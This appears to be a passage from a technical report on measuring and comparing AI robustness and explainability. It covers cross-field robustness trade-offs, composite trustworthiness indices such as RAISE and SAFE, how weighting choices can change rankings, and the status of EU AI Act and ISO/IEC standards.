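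Some relationships changed direction between fields, so a regulator cannot assume that a pattern found in one will hold in another. Better calibration went with higher accuracy on shifted data in a set of wildlife photographs, but with lower accuracy in a set of satellite images.

Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy and resistance to attack rise together, which seems to contradict the Stanford result. The results probably differ because Wenzel and colleagues compared raw error rates, and a model's errors under attack include those it makes without an attack. Corso and colleagues removed much of this overlap by dividing by normal accuracy.

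Results carry over between closely related tests. Croce and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between models' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on variations of the same dataset.

### When one defence rules out another

Making a model more resistant to one attack can make it less resistant to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for a simple task with one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose the strong clue is usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and each of 10,000 weak clues averages +0.02 for the first class and −0.02 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak clue is almost useless alone, but their sum averages +200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the class about 98% of the time.

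One attacker may change every clue by up to 0.04. This barely changes the strong clue, but it can shift the sum by 400, from +200 to −200. A second attacker may make changes that add up to at most 2, which is a limit on the L1 distance. This attacker can turn the strong clue from +1 to −1 but shift the sum by only 2. A model that relies on the strong clue resists the first attacker but not the second, and a model that relies on the sum does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no model can average less than 50% error across the two attacks, the same error rate as a program that always gives the same answer. They proved nearly the same limit for L-infinity changes combined with rotations and shifts.

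Real images are less extreme, and Tramèr and Boneh say that such simple tasks don't necessarily show what is inevitable in practice. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits to resist several types of attack at once, error was usually 5 to 10 points higher than when they trained against each type separately.

Kireev and colleagues report a similar conflict for tabular data. Defences that treated every attack as equally important could make a model weaker against attackers who target the most valuable cases. Defences designed for those attackers worked well against both kinds of attacker.

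### Evidence from speech, text and mixed inputs

Shah and colleagues tested speech models in 114 scenarios, including noise, echo, accents and attacks. These are average rises in error for two well-known models, with the everyday figures adjusted for difficulty:

| Type of change | Whisper large | Wav2Vec large |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday changes | 13.0 | 42.4 |
| One attack reused on many recordings | 6.2 | 16.6 |
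| A separate attack for each recording | 53.6 | 31.1 |

Whisper is far more robust to everyday changes but less robust to attacks tailored to each recording. The models' ranking differs even between the two kinds of attack.

The best evidence for a general link between robustness and task performance comes from language models. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, found that models answer reworded questions more consistently on tasks they do well. Consistency depended more on competence at the task than on the choice of model. They suggest that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because it will improve as performance does.

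This link is partly arithmetic. If a model gets 98% of questions right under each of two wordings, rewording can change the result on at most 4% of them. At 60%, it could change the result on up to 80%. A buyer can still take reassurance from very high accuracy under both wordings, because it limits how inconsistent the model can be. But rewording is a mild change, and the study gives no reason to expect the same link for attacks.

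Models that combine images and text don't clearly follow the pattern. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that larger models in two families were more accurate but no more robust, and sometimes less robust, particularly on images with text placed over them.

Models with several inputs also have different weak points. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) found that corrupting the text did more damage than corrupting the audio in all ten models it tested. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested robot models under 22 kinds of change. One model was weakest when the camera images changed, keeping 39.5% of its normal performance, while another was weakest when the readings of its own position changed, keeping 41.9%. Robots that fail in different situations can have similar overall scores on the benchmark.

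### Ways of building a common scale

The simplest approach is to replace scores with ranks within each field. This assumes that the competing systems are equally strong in every field. Suppose the best of ten credit models keeps 12% accuracy under attack, while the fifth-best of ten X-ray models keeps 70%. By rank, the credit model looks more robust. Effective robustness similarly depends on the comparison group. Ranks also change between tests in the same field. Canary came first on a public speech leaderboard and fifth in the tests by Shah and colleagues, while Whisper large went from tenth to first.

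Dividing each model's loss in score by that of a shared reference system preserves the size of the gaps between models. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet as the reference for corrupted images. A reference that links two fields has to work in both and be equally robust in both. AlexNet can't transcribe speech. A model that handles images and speech could serve as the reference, but it might be more robust in one field than the other. Suppose it loses 20 points on blurred images and 5 on noisy speech. An image model that loses 10 points then scores 0.5, and a speech model that loses 5 scores 1.0. The image model looks twice as robust, perhaps only because the reference is bad at blurred images.

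People could serve as the reference instead. If people lose 5 points under some change and a model loses 10, the model's relative loss is 2. This assumes that a change should be as hard for a machine as it is for a person. Shah and colleagues use a similar method. They divide errors by the predicted fall in human ratings of sound quality, so mistakes on clear recordings count for more. However, quality ratings are only a rough guide to how many words people would miss. The researchers also rescale the ratings to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, so the weights depend on which scenarios they include.

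Comparing models with people fails for changes that people can't detect. If people lose only 0.1 points, a model that loses 10 has a relative loss of 100, and a tiny error in the human figure changes the result greatly. Shah and colleagues don't use their adjustment for attacks, because each model gets a different altered recording and therefore a different adjustment. The adjustment would also be hard to apply to payment records, where people have no natural sense of noise or distortion.

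Failure probability is the most useful common scale for a regulator, because it refers to what happens in use:

expected failure rate = Σ (share of uses under each condition × failure rate under that condition).

Suppose 5% of a hospital's X-rays are noisy, and the software fails on 20% of those and 5% of the rest. Its expected failure rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 5% = 5.75%. If 40% of reports are dictated in noisy rooms, and the transcription program makes a serious mistake in 12% of those and 2% of the others, its expected failure rate is 6%. The two rates are almost equal, although noise raises the X-ray software's failure rate by 15 percentage points and the transcription program's by only 10.

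This requires knowing how often each condition occurs. Attackers choose when to attack, so past frequencies may be useless. A failure may also do far more harm in one product than another. Corso and colleagues note that aviation rules can require failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, while much higher rates may be acceptable in medicine when the alternative is also risky. Testing alone can't confirm a rate as low as one in a billion, because by the 3/n rule it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation.

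The most ambitious approach is item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It gives each system an ability θ and each test item a difficulty b. In the simplest version, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) describes,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of getting an item of difficulty 0 right and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. Many studies multiply the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, by a number that reflects how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. The method can compare systems that took different tests, provided the tests share some items or some other systems took both. Tests for an image classifier and a speech program usually have no such link, so the zero points of their scales are unrelated.

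The method also assumes that one ability, or a known small number of them, explains the results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied it to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks and found that one safety ability could not summarise the results but three could. Even a single benchmark may measure more than one ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) favours three dimensions for HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. For image models, Wenzel and colleagues needed four factors to describe their measures, including a separate one for natural shifts.

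A latent scale can also change how large the gap between two models looks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the ability scores put models in almost the same order as the raw safety scores, but models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 could be nearly five units apart on the ability scale. This is partly reasonable, since the first model fails 43 times as often. But the estimate for a model that almost never fails is based on very few failures, so a large gap at the top of the scale may be uncertain.

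### A test for two published scores

Someone who wants to compare two published scores can ask these questions:

1. Do both scores measure the same behaviour, or the same kind of explanation for the same user and purpose?
2. Did both systems face the same change, at a size that means the same thing for each?
3. Did the testers use the same cases, or samples from the same population?
4. Did they have the same access and make the same effort, including the same attack and number of attempts?
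5. Do the scores use the same formula, and would guessing earn the same score on both?
6. Is the difference larger than its margin of error?

If every answer is yes, the reader can compare the scores directly. If the answer to the last question is no, the results don't show which system is better. If any other answer is no, the reader needs a new test or a common scale whose assumptions hold.

Suppose two X-ray products lose 4 and 6 points under the same noise, but each vendor used its own hospital's images. The comparison fails the third question because the images differ. If each loss has a standard error of 1.5 points, the 2-point difference between them has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points, so the comparison also fails the sixth question. The hospital should run both products on a larger set of its own X-rays. The comparison of the regulator's three products fails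 the first question. Unless the regulator knows how often each product will meet difficult conditions and how much harm its failures do, it should judge each one against the requirements of its own use.

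## Combining several measures into one score

A hospital choosing between X-ray systems that it has scored for robustness and explainability weighs one property against the other, whether or not anyone writes down how. The strongest argument for a single index is that it makes the weights explicit, so others can dispute them. Buyers also tend to ignore a profile of twenty numbers, or to pick out the few that support a choice they have already made. Other fields use composite indices, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income.

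AI has no standard score that combines several measures. According to an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, no standardised metrics yet provide an integrated assessment of trustworthiness. Researchers have made several proposals, including RAISE and SAFE.

### RAISE

Nguyen and Do (2025), in *RAISE*, combine 21 metrics for models that use tabular data, such as loan applications. They rescale each metric so that 1 is ideal, then average the metrics within four dimensions. The overall score in their results is the plain mean of the four:

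responsibility = (explainability + fairness + robustness + sustainability) / 4.

Robustness here means resistance to small changes in the input. It is measured by the loss of accuracy under a one-step gradient attack, a CLEVER score, and the sensitivity of the model's error to its input. These metrics don't test natural changes, such as a new group of customers. Explainability means the quality of SHAP attributions, measured without human readers on eight metrics from the Quantus toolkit, two each for faithfulness, stability, randomisation checks and brevity.

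Nguyen and Do trained three kinds of neural network to similar predictive performance on three datasets. These are the results for a set of German loan applications:

| | Explainability | Fairness | Robustness | Sustainability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Transformer | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

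The dimensions have equal weights, but the transformer comes last because of its sustainability score. Sustainability scores range from 0.25 to 0.99, while explainability scores range only from 0.50 to 0.56. Without sustainability, the transformer comes second with 0.77, just behind the perceptron's 0.79. On the other two datasets, the three robustness scores differ by less than 0.01, so robustness has almost no effect on the ranking.

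Averaging also hides conflicts between measures of the same dimension. The ResNet lost less accuracy under attack than the perceptron (4 points versus 5), but its robustness score is far lower because it scored zero on sensitivity. Nguyen and Do themselves call the four-part profile more informative than the overall score.

### SAFE and the rank graduation metrics

SAFE, from Paolo Giudici's group at the University of Pavia, stands for security, accuracy, fairness and explainability, where security means robustness. The group wants one formula that works whether a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, an ordered category or an amount.

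Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues (2025), in *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data*, set out the formula. Take two lists of numbers, Y and Z, for the same cases, with no negative values in Y. Plot three running totals of Y: from smallest to largest (L), from largest to smallest (L′), and in the order that Z gives (C). Then

RGX = 1 − (area between C and L) / (area between L′ and L).

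The result is 1 if Z ranks the cases as Y does and 0 if it reverses them. Different lists give different metrics:

- Accuracy (RGA) compares the true values with the predictions. For yes-or-no outcomes it equals AUC.
- Robustness (RGR) compares the predictions on the original data with those on altered data.
- Explainability (RGE) compares the full model's predictions with those of a model that lacks one input. The published scores are 1 minus RGX, so an input scores higher if removing it reorders the predictions more.

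Suppose a bank's model predicts losses of 1, 2 and 3 thousand pounds on three loans. The running totals are 1, 3 and 6 starting from the smallest loss, and 3, 5 and 6 starting from the largest. If altered data make the first two loans swap places in the ranking, the running totals become 2, 3 and 6. Together, these exceed the first set by 1, and the largest possible excess is 4, so RGR is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

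If every predicted loss instead rises by a thousand pounds, the order stays the same and RGR is a perfect 1, although the bank would now set aside the wrong amount. Babaei and Giudici (2025), in *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence*, therefore offer a version for continuous predictions that uses R-squared:

robustness = 1 − Σ(ŷᵢ − ŷᵢ*)² / Σ(ŷᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the original prediction, ŷᵢ* is the prediction after the change and ȳ is the average true value. If that average is 2 in the loan example, the two versions disagree about which change is worse:

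| Predicted losses after the change | Rank version | R-squared version |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | −0.5 |

The R-squared version can also fall below zero, so it doesn't fit a scale from 0 to 1.

For explainability, Babaei and Giudici apply the same formula to predictions with and without one input. The printed formula gives 1 to an input whose removal changes nothing, but they describe 0 as the score for an unimportant input. Anyone reusing the formula would need to leave out the "1 −" to match that description.

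They tested both versions on a model of salary growth among bank employees, swapping the top 5% and bottom 5% of observations for every input. The model's robustness was 0.76 by ranks and 0.04 by R-squared. They recommend ranks when only the order matters and R-squared when the amounts do. This advice is sensible, but the "robustness" in a SAFE index could then be either 0.76 or 0.04 for the same model and the same change.

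The explainability metric measures how much a model depends on an input, not how well people understand the model. Auricchio and colleagues used a linear regression and a small neural network to predict environmental, social and governance scores for 1,062 firms. When they modelled the three scores together, the network got higher explainability scores for all six inputs, even though a person could check the regression by hand. For one measure of earnings, the network scored 0.291 and the regression 0.0009.

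A low score can be desirable. Giudici's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance* includes a model assessment, written by AI agents, that gives race an explainability score of 0.0001. Under the formula, this means that removing race hardly changed the ranking, but the agents interpreted it as a lack of understanding of how race affects the predictions.

The robustness test on the 1,062 firms has a different flaw. Auricchio and colleagues added random noise to the models' predictions, not their inputs, so the scores (0.840 for the network and 0.786 for the regression) don't show how well either model would perform on altered data.

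The group has not settled on one way to combine the metrics. *S.A.F.E. metrics for high quality artificial Intelligence in finance*, by Giudici, Babaei and Raffinetti, cites a 2026 paper by Giudici and Kolesnikov that integrates them into a single measurement. *Statistical Methods for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers schemes ranging from weighted means to decision-theoretic methods.

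### How weights and rescaling pick the winner

Suppose system P scores 0.9 on robustness and 0.4 on explainability, while system Q scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, Q scores higher overall, by 0.70 to 0.65. With weights of 0.7 for robustness and 0.3 for explainability, P scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.66. P ranks first whenever robustness has a weight above about 57%, and a buyer can't determine from the scores alone whether the weight should be that high.

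Weighted averaging also requires the size of the gaps between scores to be meaningful. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) objects to averaging ordinal criteria such as interpretability for this reason. If the explainability scores show only that Q is better than P, Q's 0.8 could just as well be 0.6. With equal weights, Q's average would then be 0.60, and P would win.

Many indices first rescale each property so that the worst entrant gets 0 and the best gets 1:

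rescaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst).

This makes the result depend on who else enters. Here are P and Q with equal weights and two different rivals:

| Third system (robustness, explainability) | P | Q | Third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (0.1, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Y (0.7, 0.1) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Replacing X with Y reverses the order of P and Q in the combined score, even though neither X nor Y comes close to winning. X's very low robustness stretches the robustness scale, which shrinks P's lead on that measure. Y stretches the explainability scale in the same way, which shrinks Q's lead there.

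RAISE has a similar weakness, because it scales the sustainability metrics by the largest value among the models. Adding a model with ten times the current maximum on every sustainability metric would raise the transformer's sustainability score on the German loans from 0.25 to 0.92. Its overall score would rise to 0.81 and overtake the ResNet's 0.75, although neither model had changed. Fixing the scale's end points in advance, as the Human Development Index does, avoids this problem.

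Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied this kind of instability in 18 benchmarks that combine several tasks. Where a benchmark averages scores, they replaced some of a task's answers with random ones. This keeps the models in the same order on that task but narrows the gaps between their scores, so it works like reducing the task's weight. They then searched for the combination of changes that moved the overall ranking most. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the further the overall ranking could move (correlation 0.96). These are worst cases, and the benchmarks combined tasks rather than properties, but an index of robustness and explainability would probably behave like the less stable benchmarks whenever the two properties rank systems differently.

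If you average ranks instead of scores, the order of two models can still depend on which others are included. Gordienko and colleagues ranked language models by accuracy, speed and length of output in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others. In world history, the added model was less accurate than all 15 existing models, but adding it moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus.

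A majority vote among the metrics compares two models at a time, so adding another model can't change the result between them. However, the results can form a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. Such cycles appeared in 51 subjects. With only two properties, a vote can't separate P from Q, because each wins on one property.

### Do robustness and explainability rise together?

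The weights in a combined score would matter less if the most robust systems were also the easiest to explain, and some evidence from images suggests they may be. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that networks that resist attacks produce heat maps that look more like the input images.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) compared two networks that read handwritten digits. Its explanations are sets of pixels that guarantee the answer as long as the other pixels change only within a limit. Training on attacked images raised the share of digits with robust answers from 4% to 52.3%. Among the digits that the networks read correctly but not robustly, the average explanation shrank from 177 to 128 pixels.

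Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. A heat map that resembles the image is plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model. The size of a formal explanation depends on how much the pixels outside it can change without changing the model's answer, so a more robust model tends to have smaller explanations almost by definition.

The link between robustness and explainability may not hold outside images. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), training on attacked inputs can make explanations less faithful in fields where robust features don't match patterns that people perceive. It also describes attacks that greatly change a model's explanation without changing its answer, so robust answers don't guarantee robust explanations. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that such goals conflict because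 each requires a model to stay constant under different changes, and that causal methods could reduce the conflict.

The RAISE results show no consistent relationship between robustness and explainability. On the German loan data, the ResNet scored lowest on both, while on the diabetes hospital data, the transformer scored highest on explainability and lowest on robustness. Three models per dataset are too few to establish a relationship, so a buyer still has to measure both properties.

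### Can good explanations make up for fragility?

A weighted sum assumes that a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another. With equal weights, a system that loses 0.1 in robustness and gains 0.1 in explainability keeps the same score.

Suppose the robustness score is the share of noisy X-rays that the software reads correctly. In 100 such images, P makes 10 mistakes and Q makes 40. For Q to do as well as P, its explanations would have to help staff catch at least 30 of those 40, even if staff caught none of P's. Explanations might do this, but they can also make people worse at correcting mistakes, as showing people the model's weights did in the apartment-price experiments. The hospital can check whether the explanations compensate by counting the mistakes that staff and software make together on noisy images, which doesn't require weighting the two scores.

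Robustness can't always make up for poor explanations. A lender that must give reasons for refusing a loan still has to do so even if its model is perfectly robust.

Multiplying the scores makes it harder for a high score to make up for a low one. Giudici gives combined figures for five models that forecast the price of Bitcoin. His slides give no formula, but four of the five figures equal 1 minus the product of the scores for sustainability, accuracy and explainability, so lower is better. RBF comes first, with 0.45 for accuracy and 0.54 for explainability. A plain average of the scores would put GRU first, with 0.89 for accuracy and 0.18 for explainability. GRU's forecasting error was less than half of RBF's, so the choice between adding and multiplying has a large effect on the ranking here.

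With minimum requirements, a high score on one property can't make up for a score below the minimum on another. If the hospital requires 0.6 on each property, only Q passes. If it requires 0.7 for robustness and 0.5 for explainability, both fail and the hospital should keep looking, whereas a weighted sum would still have ranked one of them first. Minimums also make gaming harder. A vendor can raise a weighted sum by improving whichever part takes the least effort. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) models this problem by assigning each task its own level of effort needed to manipulate it.

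Minimums also have drawbacks. Scoring further above the minimum makes no difference, and if the minimum is 0.60, a score of 0.59 fails while 0.61 passes, even when the margin of error is larger than the gap. The hospital can reduce the second problem by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the minimum.

The minimums should be based on the harm a failure would cause. Babaei and Giudici suggest deriving thresholds from a statistical test, for example a test statistic of 1.96 at the 5% level. The test shows whether a change in the predictions is larger than chance would explain, but with enough data even a harmless change would exceed the threshold.

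A profile keeps all the information but doesn't determine which system to choose. It works best when the buyer has already ruled out systems that fall below the minimums and can compare the few that remain on the properties that matter most for the job. A buyer who still wants an index to decide between them should fix the weights and end points before seeing any scores, and report how much the weights could change before a different system would win.

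With three or more criteria, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether the data support a single ranking before publishing one. If the majority votes are consistent, the evaluator reports the full ranking. If they aren't, the evaluator looks for one model that beats all the others or, failing that, a shortlist whose members each beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets, 40 supported a full ranking, another 21 had a single winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

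## What official standards require and what a report should contain

Buyers can set their own minimum requirements, but the law also sets some. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include much medical software and models used to judge people's creditworthiness. The Act sets no minimum score for robustness or explainability and leaves the technical detail to standards, most of which are unfinished.

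### Duties and dates under the AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A system that keeps learning after release also needs protection against feedback loops, in which its biased outputs influence its later training. Tamponi and colleagues call these provisions vague because they contain no metrics or thresholds. To address this gap, the Act tasks the European Commission with encouraging the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

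The article treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue, not a robustness issue. A vendor could therefore meet the robustness duty with tests that include no attacks, so a buyer who wants evidence about attacks should look for it under cybersecurity.

Article 13 requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to give the deployer (the organisation that uses it) instructions for use. These must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change them. The system must also be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A hospital will therefore receive some robustness figures with its X-ray software, but the provider chooses how to measure them.

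Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. If a bank refuses someone a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output, that person can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the applicant considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The article doesn't require a feature attribution or a faithfulness score, so a plain letter could be enough, though a letter that misdescribed the model would be hard to defend as meaningful.

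The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, depend on the type of system:

| System | Articles 13 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
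| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that EU product-safety law covers | 2 August 2028 |

The bank's credit model belongs in the first row. The X-ray software belongs in the second if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 15, so a bank shouldn't assume that the postponement covers it.

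For aircraft and certain other products, Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under the law for that sector, according to A&O Shearman. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet the Act's robustness duty mainly through aviation rules.

### The missing European robustness standard

A harmonised standard would make "appropriate" easier to interpret by turning the legal requirement into technical specifications. Following such a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has listed it in its Official Journal, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must then show that the system does not meet the requirement.

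The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas. Robustness, accuracy and transparency each have their own entry on the list, but explainability does not. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The lack of standards was one reason for the postponement.

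The robustness standard has also changed its number, so it is easy to confuse with another document. An early list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, shows EN 18229 in two parts, with Part 1 covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covering accuracy and robustness. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*, an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, still has the accuracy and robustness title for Part 2, at a stage dated 5 May 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed Part 2 as transparency and had no entry for accuracy or robustness.

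Accuracy and robustness, which an earlier draft covered jointly, reappeared as separate projects on 4 August 2026. The German standards body DIN lists that start date for both Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, in its *AI trustworthiness framework* project pages. Part 5 is a registered project with no draft, so nobody can comply with it yet, although its drafters may be able to reuse text from the joint draft.

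The draft standard prEN 18229-2 now covers transparency, so older references that cite it for accuracy and robustness lead to the wrong document. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, tells readers to watch this draft for accuracy and robustness. DIN's page for it has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary that describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* confirms that transparency is the current subject.

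As of October 2026, the European Parliament timeline listed only one published harmonised standard for the AI Act. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, so complying with it does not show how robust a product is. A draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, covers attacks. It went out for public comment in May 2026, and publication is expected in January 2027.

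Haste could affect the quality of the remaining standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, they can also skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. They call these measures exceptional and stress that the enquiry remains open to everyone. This may not satisfy critics of the process. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to secure more openness from the organisations that write the standards.

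### ISO/IEC 24029: three kinds of evidence

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 is much further along, though it covers only neural networks. Its parts have different purposes.

Part 1 (ISO, 2021) is a technical report that gives an overview of existing methods and sets no requirements for systems to meet. It divides the methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure how far performance falls, formal methods supply proofs under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. The report also lists performance measures such as precision, recall and AUC.

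Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods. A tester using it must specify the expected behaviour in detail before trying to prove anything. *Review of EU and international standards* (2026), from GuardAI, a project on safety-critical AI, singled out Parts 1 and 2 as directly applicable to such systems. As of late 2025, Europe had adopted Part 1 but not Part 2, according to Tamponi and colleagues.

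Part 3 covers statistical methods. In June 2026, ISO/IEC listed it as under development, with voting on the draft closed. The details below come from the December 2025 draft, so the final version may differ.

The draft first distinguishes tests within the system's intended domain from tests outside it. For software that transcribes German as people speak it in Germany, background noise is a problem within the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing on Austrian speakers shows users what to expect if they try the product in Austria, though it still isn't intended for use there. The tester has to document whether a test measures robustness within the domain or outside it.

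The draft then describes four properties that a tester might want to check:

- Stability means that the output doesn't change under a specified perturbation. The pneumonia software gives the same answer when an X-ray becomes slightly noisier.
- Sensitivity concerns whether the output, or the model's confidence, stays within a set range as the input varies. The estimated chance of pneumonia might move by no more than five points.
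- Relevance concerns whether the right parts of the input influence the output. A radiologist might check that the software responds to the lungs and not to a metal token.
- Reachability applies to agents, and concerns whether a series of actions could lead to a particular set of states. A delivery robot, for example, should never end up on the stairs.

The robustness standard involves explainability because testers checking relevance need an explanation method to find out which inputs mattered. ISO/IEC caution that people judge each explanation subjectively, one input at a time, and that generalising from these judgements amplifies their bias. A faulty heat map could also make a robust model fail the relevance check. For reachability, sampling can miss the rare sequences that lead to disaster, so the draft recommends statistical tests only when the range of possible outputs is small enough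 to cover well.

### Five families of measure, and who sets the limit

To measure these properties, the draft offers five families of methods:

| Family | What the tester measures | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The fall in a score such as accuracy between normal and changed conditions | A drop below a limit set beforehand |
| Targeted response | The share of cases in which a particular perturbation causes the wrong response | A failure rate below a limit set beforehand |
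| Separability | An estimate of the smallest change that alters the answer | No pass mark; for comparing models |
| Statistical reliability engineering | The estimated probability that the system violates the requirement | A probability below a critical level set beforehand |
| Curvature | How simple a shape the network's outputs form | No pass mark; for comparing models |

The first two families cover most of the tests of natural changes described earlier, including CheckList. The separability example estimates how steeply the output can change, as CLEVER does, so hidden gradients could inflate its result too. Curvature measures assume that a robust network arranges its outputs in a smooth, simple shape, and they apply only if the data lie close to such a shape. ISO/IEC advise against using either of these two families alone as an absolute assessment. This is a recommendation ("should")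 and not a requirement ("shall"), so a vendor could ignore it and still claim to follow the document.

The methods in the reliability family vary in value. Some search efficiently for rare failures and estimate their probability. The draft also includes two methods that don't change the input. One is output entropy, which can indicate confidence even when the model is wrong. The other is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and treats widely varying answers as a sign of instability.

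For the three families with a pass mark, the user has to set the limit before the assessment and justify it by the task, the domain and the context of use. If nobody sets one when the project starts, the developers must do so during design, using a baseline measurement. The draft contains no numerical limits. If one vendor of X-ray software allows a drop of 3 points and its product loses 2, while another allows 10 and its product loses 9, both can report that their product is robust under the same standard. Certificates of robustness for different products can therefore be compared only if they also give the limit.

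Another weakness of the pass rule is that it compares the measured drop with the limit without accounting for the margin of error. Model B from the earlier example would pass a 10-point limit with its measured drop of 9 points, even though its confidence interval reached 12.5. A buyer can easily correct this by requiring the whole interval to fall within the limit.

Many of the draft's procedural requirements would improve current practice. The tester has to try perturbations one at a time where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. A model that handles noise and blur separately may fail on an X-ray that has both. If the developer moves the network to hardware with a different numerical precision, the draft recommends checking that the network still meets its limits. During use, the operator has to test it regularly on fresh, representative data against the same limits, and more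 often if the risk is high. A network that continues to learn needs tests on both new and old data.

The draft also distinguishes three kinds of test data. A tester can automatically alter an ordinary dataset, use matched pairs that differ only in the condition of interest, or compare two separate collections. Matched pairs show the cause of a drop in performance more clearly than separate collections do, but they aren't always possible. For example, the same patient can't attend two hospitals with the same illness on the same day.

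ISO lists a possible Part 5 of the series that would extend the methodology to other algorithms, but the page for it shows no activity after the initial proposal in May 2024.

### ISO/IEC TS 6254 on explainability

ISO published the corresponding document on explainability, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, in September 2025. According to ISO (2025), it describes approaches and methods and gives guidance on which suit which objectives. Neither its scope nor its definitions set a metric or a pass mark.

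The document mainly contributes vocabulary. Its last draft before publication (ISO, 2025) defines explainability as the property that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. A claim of explainability that doesn't name an audience would therefore not fit the definition.

The draft also allows an explanation to express either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification gives information that would be enough to reach the decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode, but the applicant's debts alone would have been enough for a refusal. A letter citing the debts is a justification but not a rationale. A buyer who needs faithful explanations therefore has to ask specifically for a rationale.

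Two other definitions come close to being measurable, though neither includes a formula. "Behavioural accuracy" is how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. A natural measure of this is the rate of agreement, such as the 92% of applications on which the rule list agreed with the bank's model. "Simulatability" has much the same meaning as in Lipton's scheme. The document also has a clause on evaluating explanations and an annex on their hazards, including confirmation bias, information overload and overly persuasive explanations.

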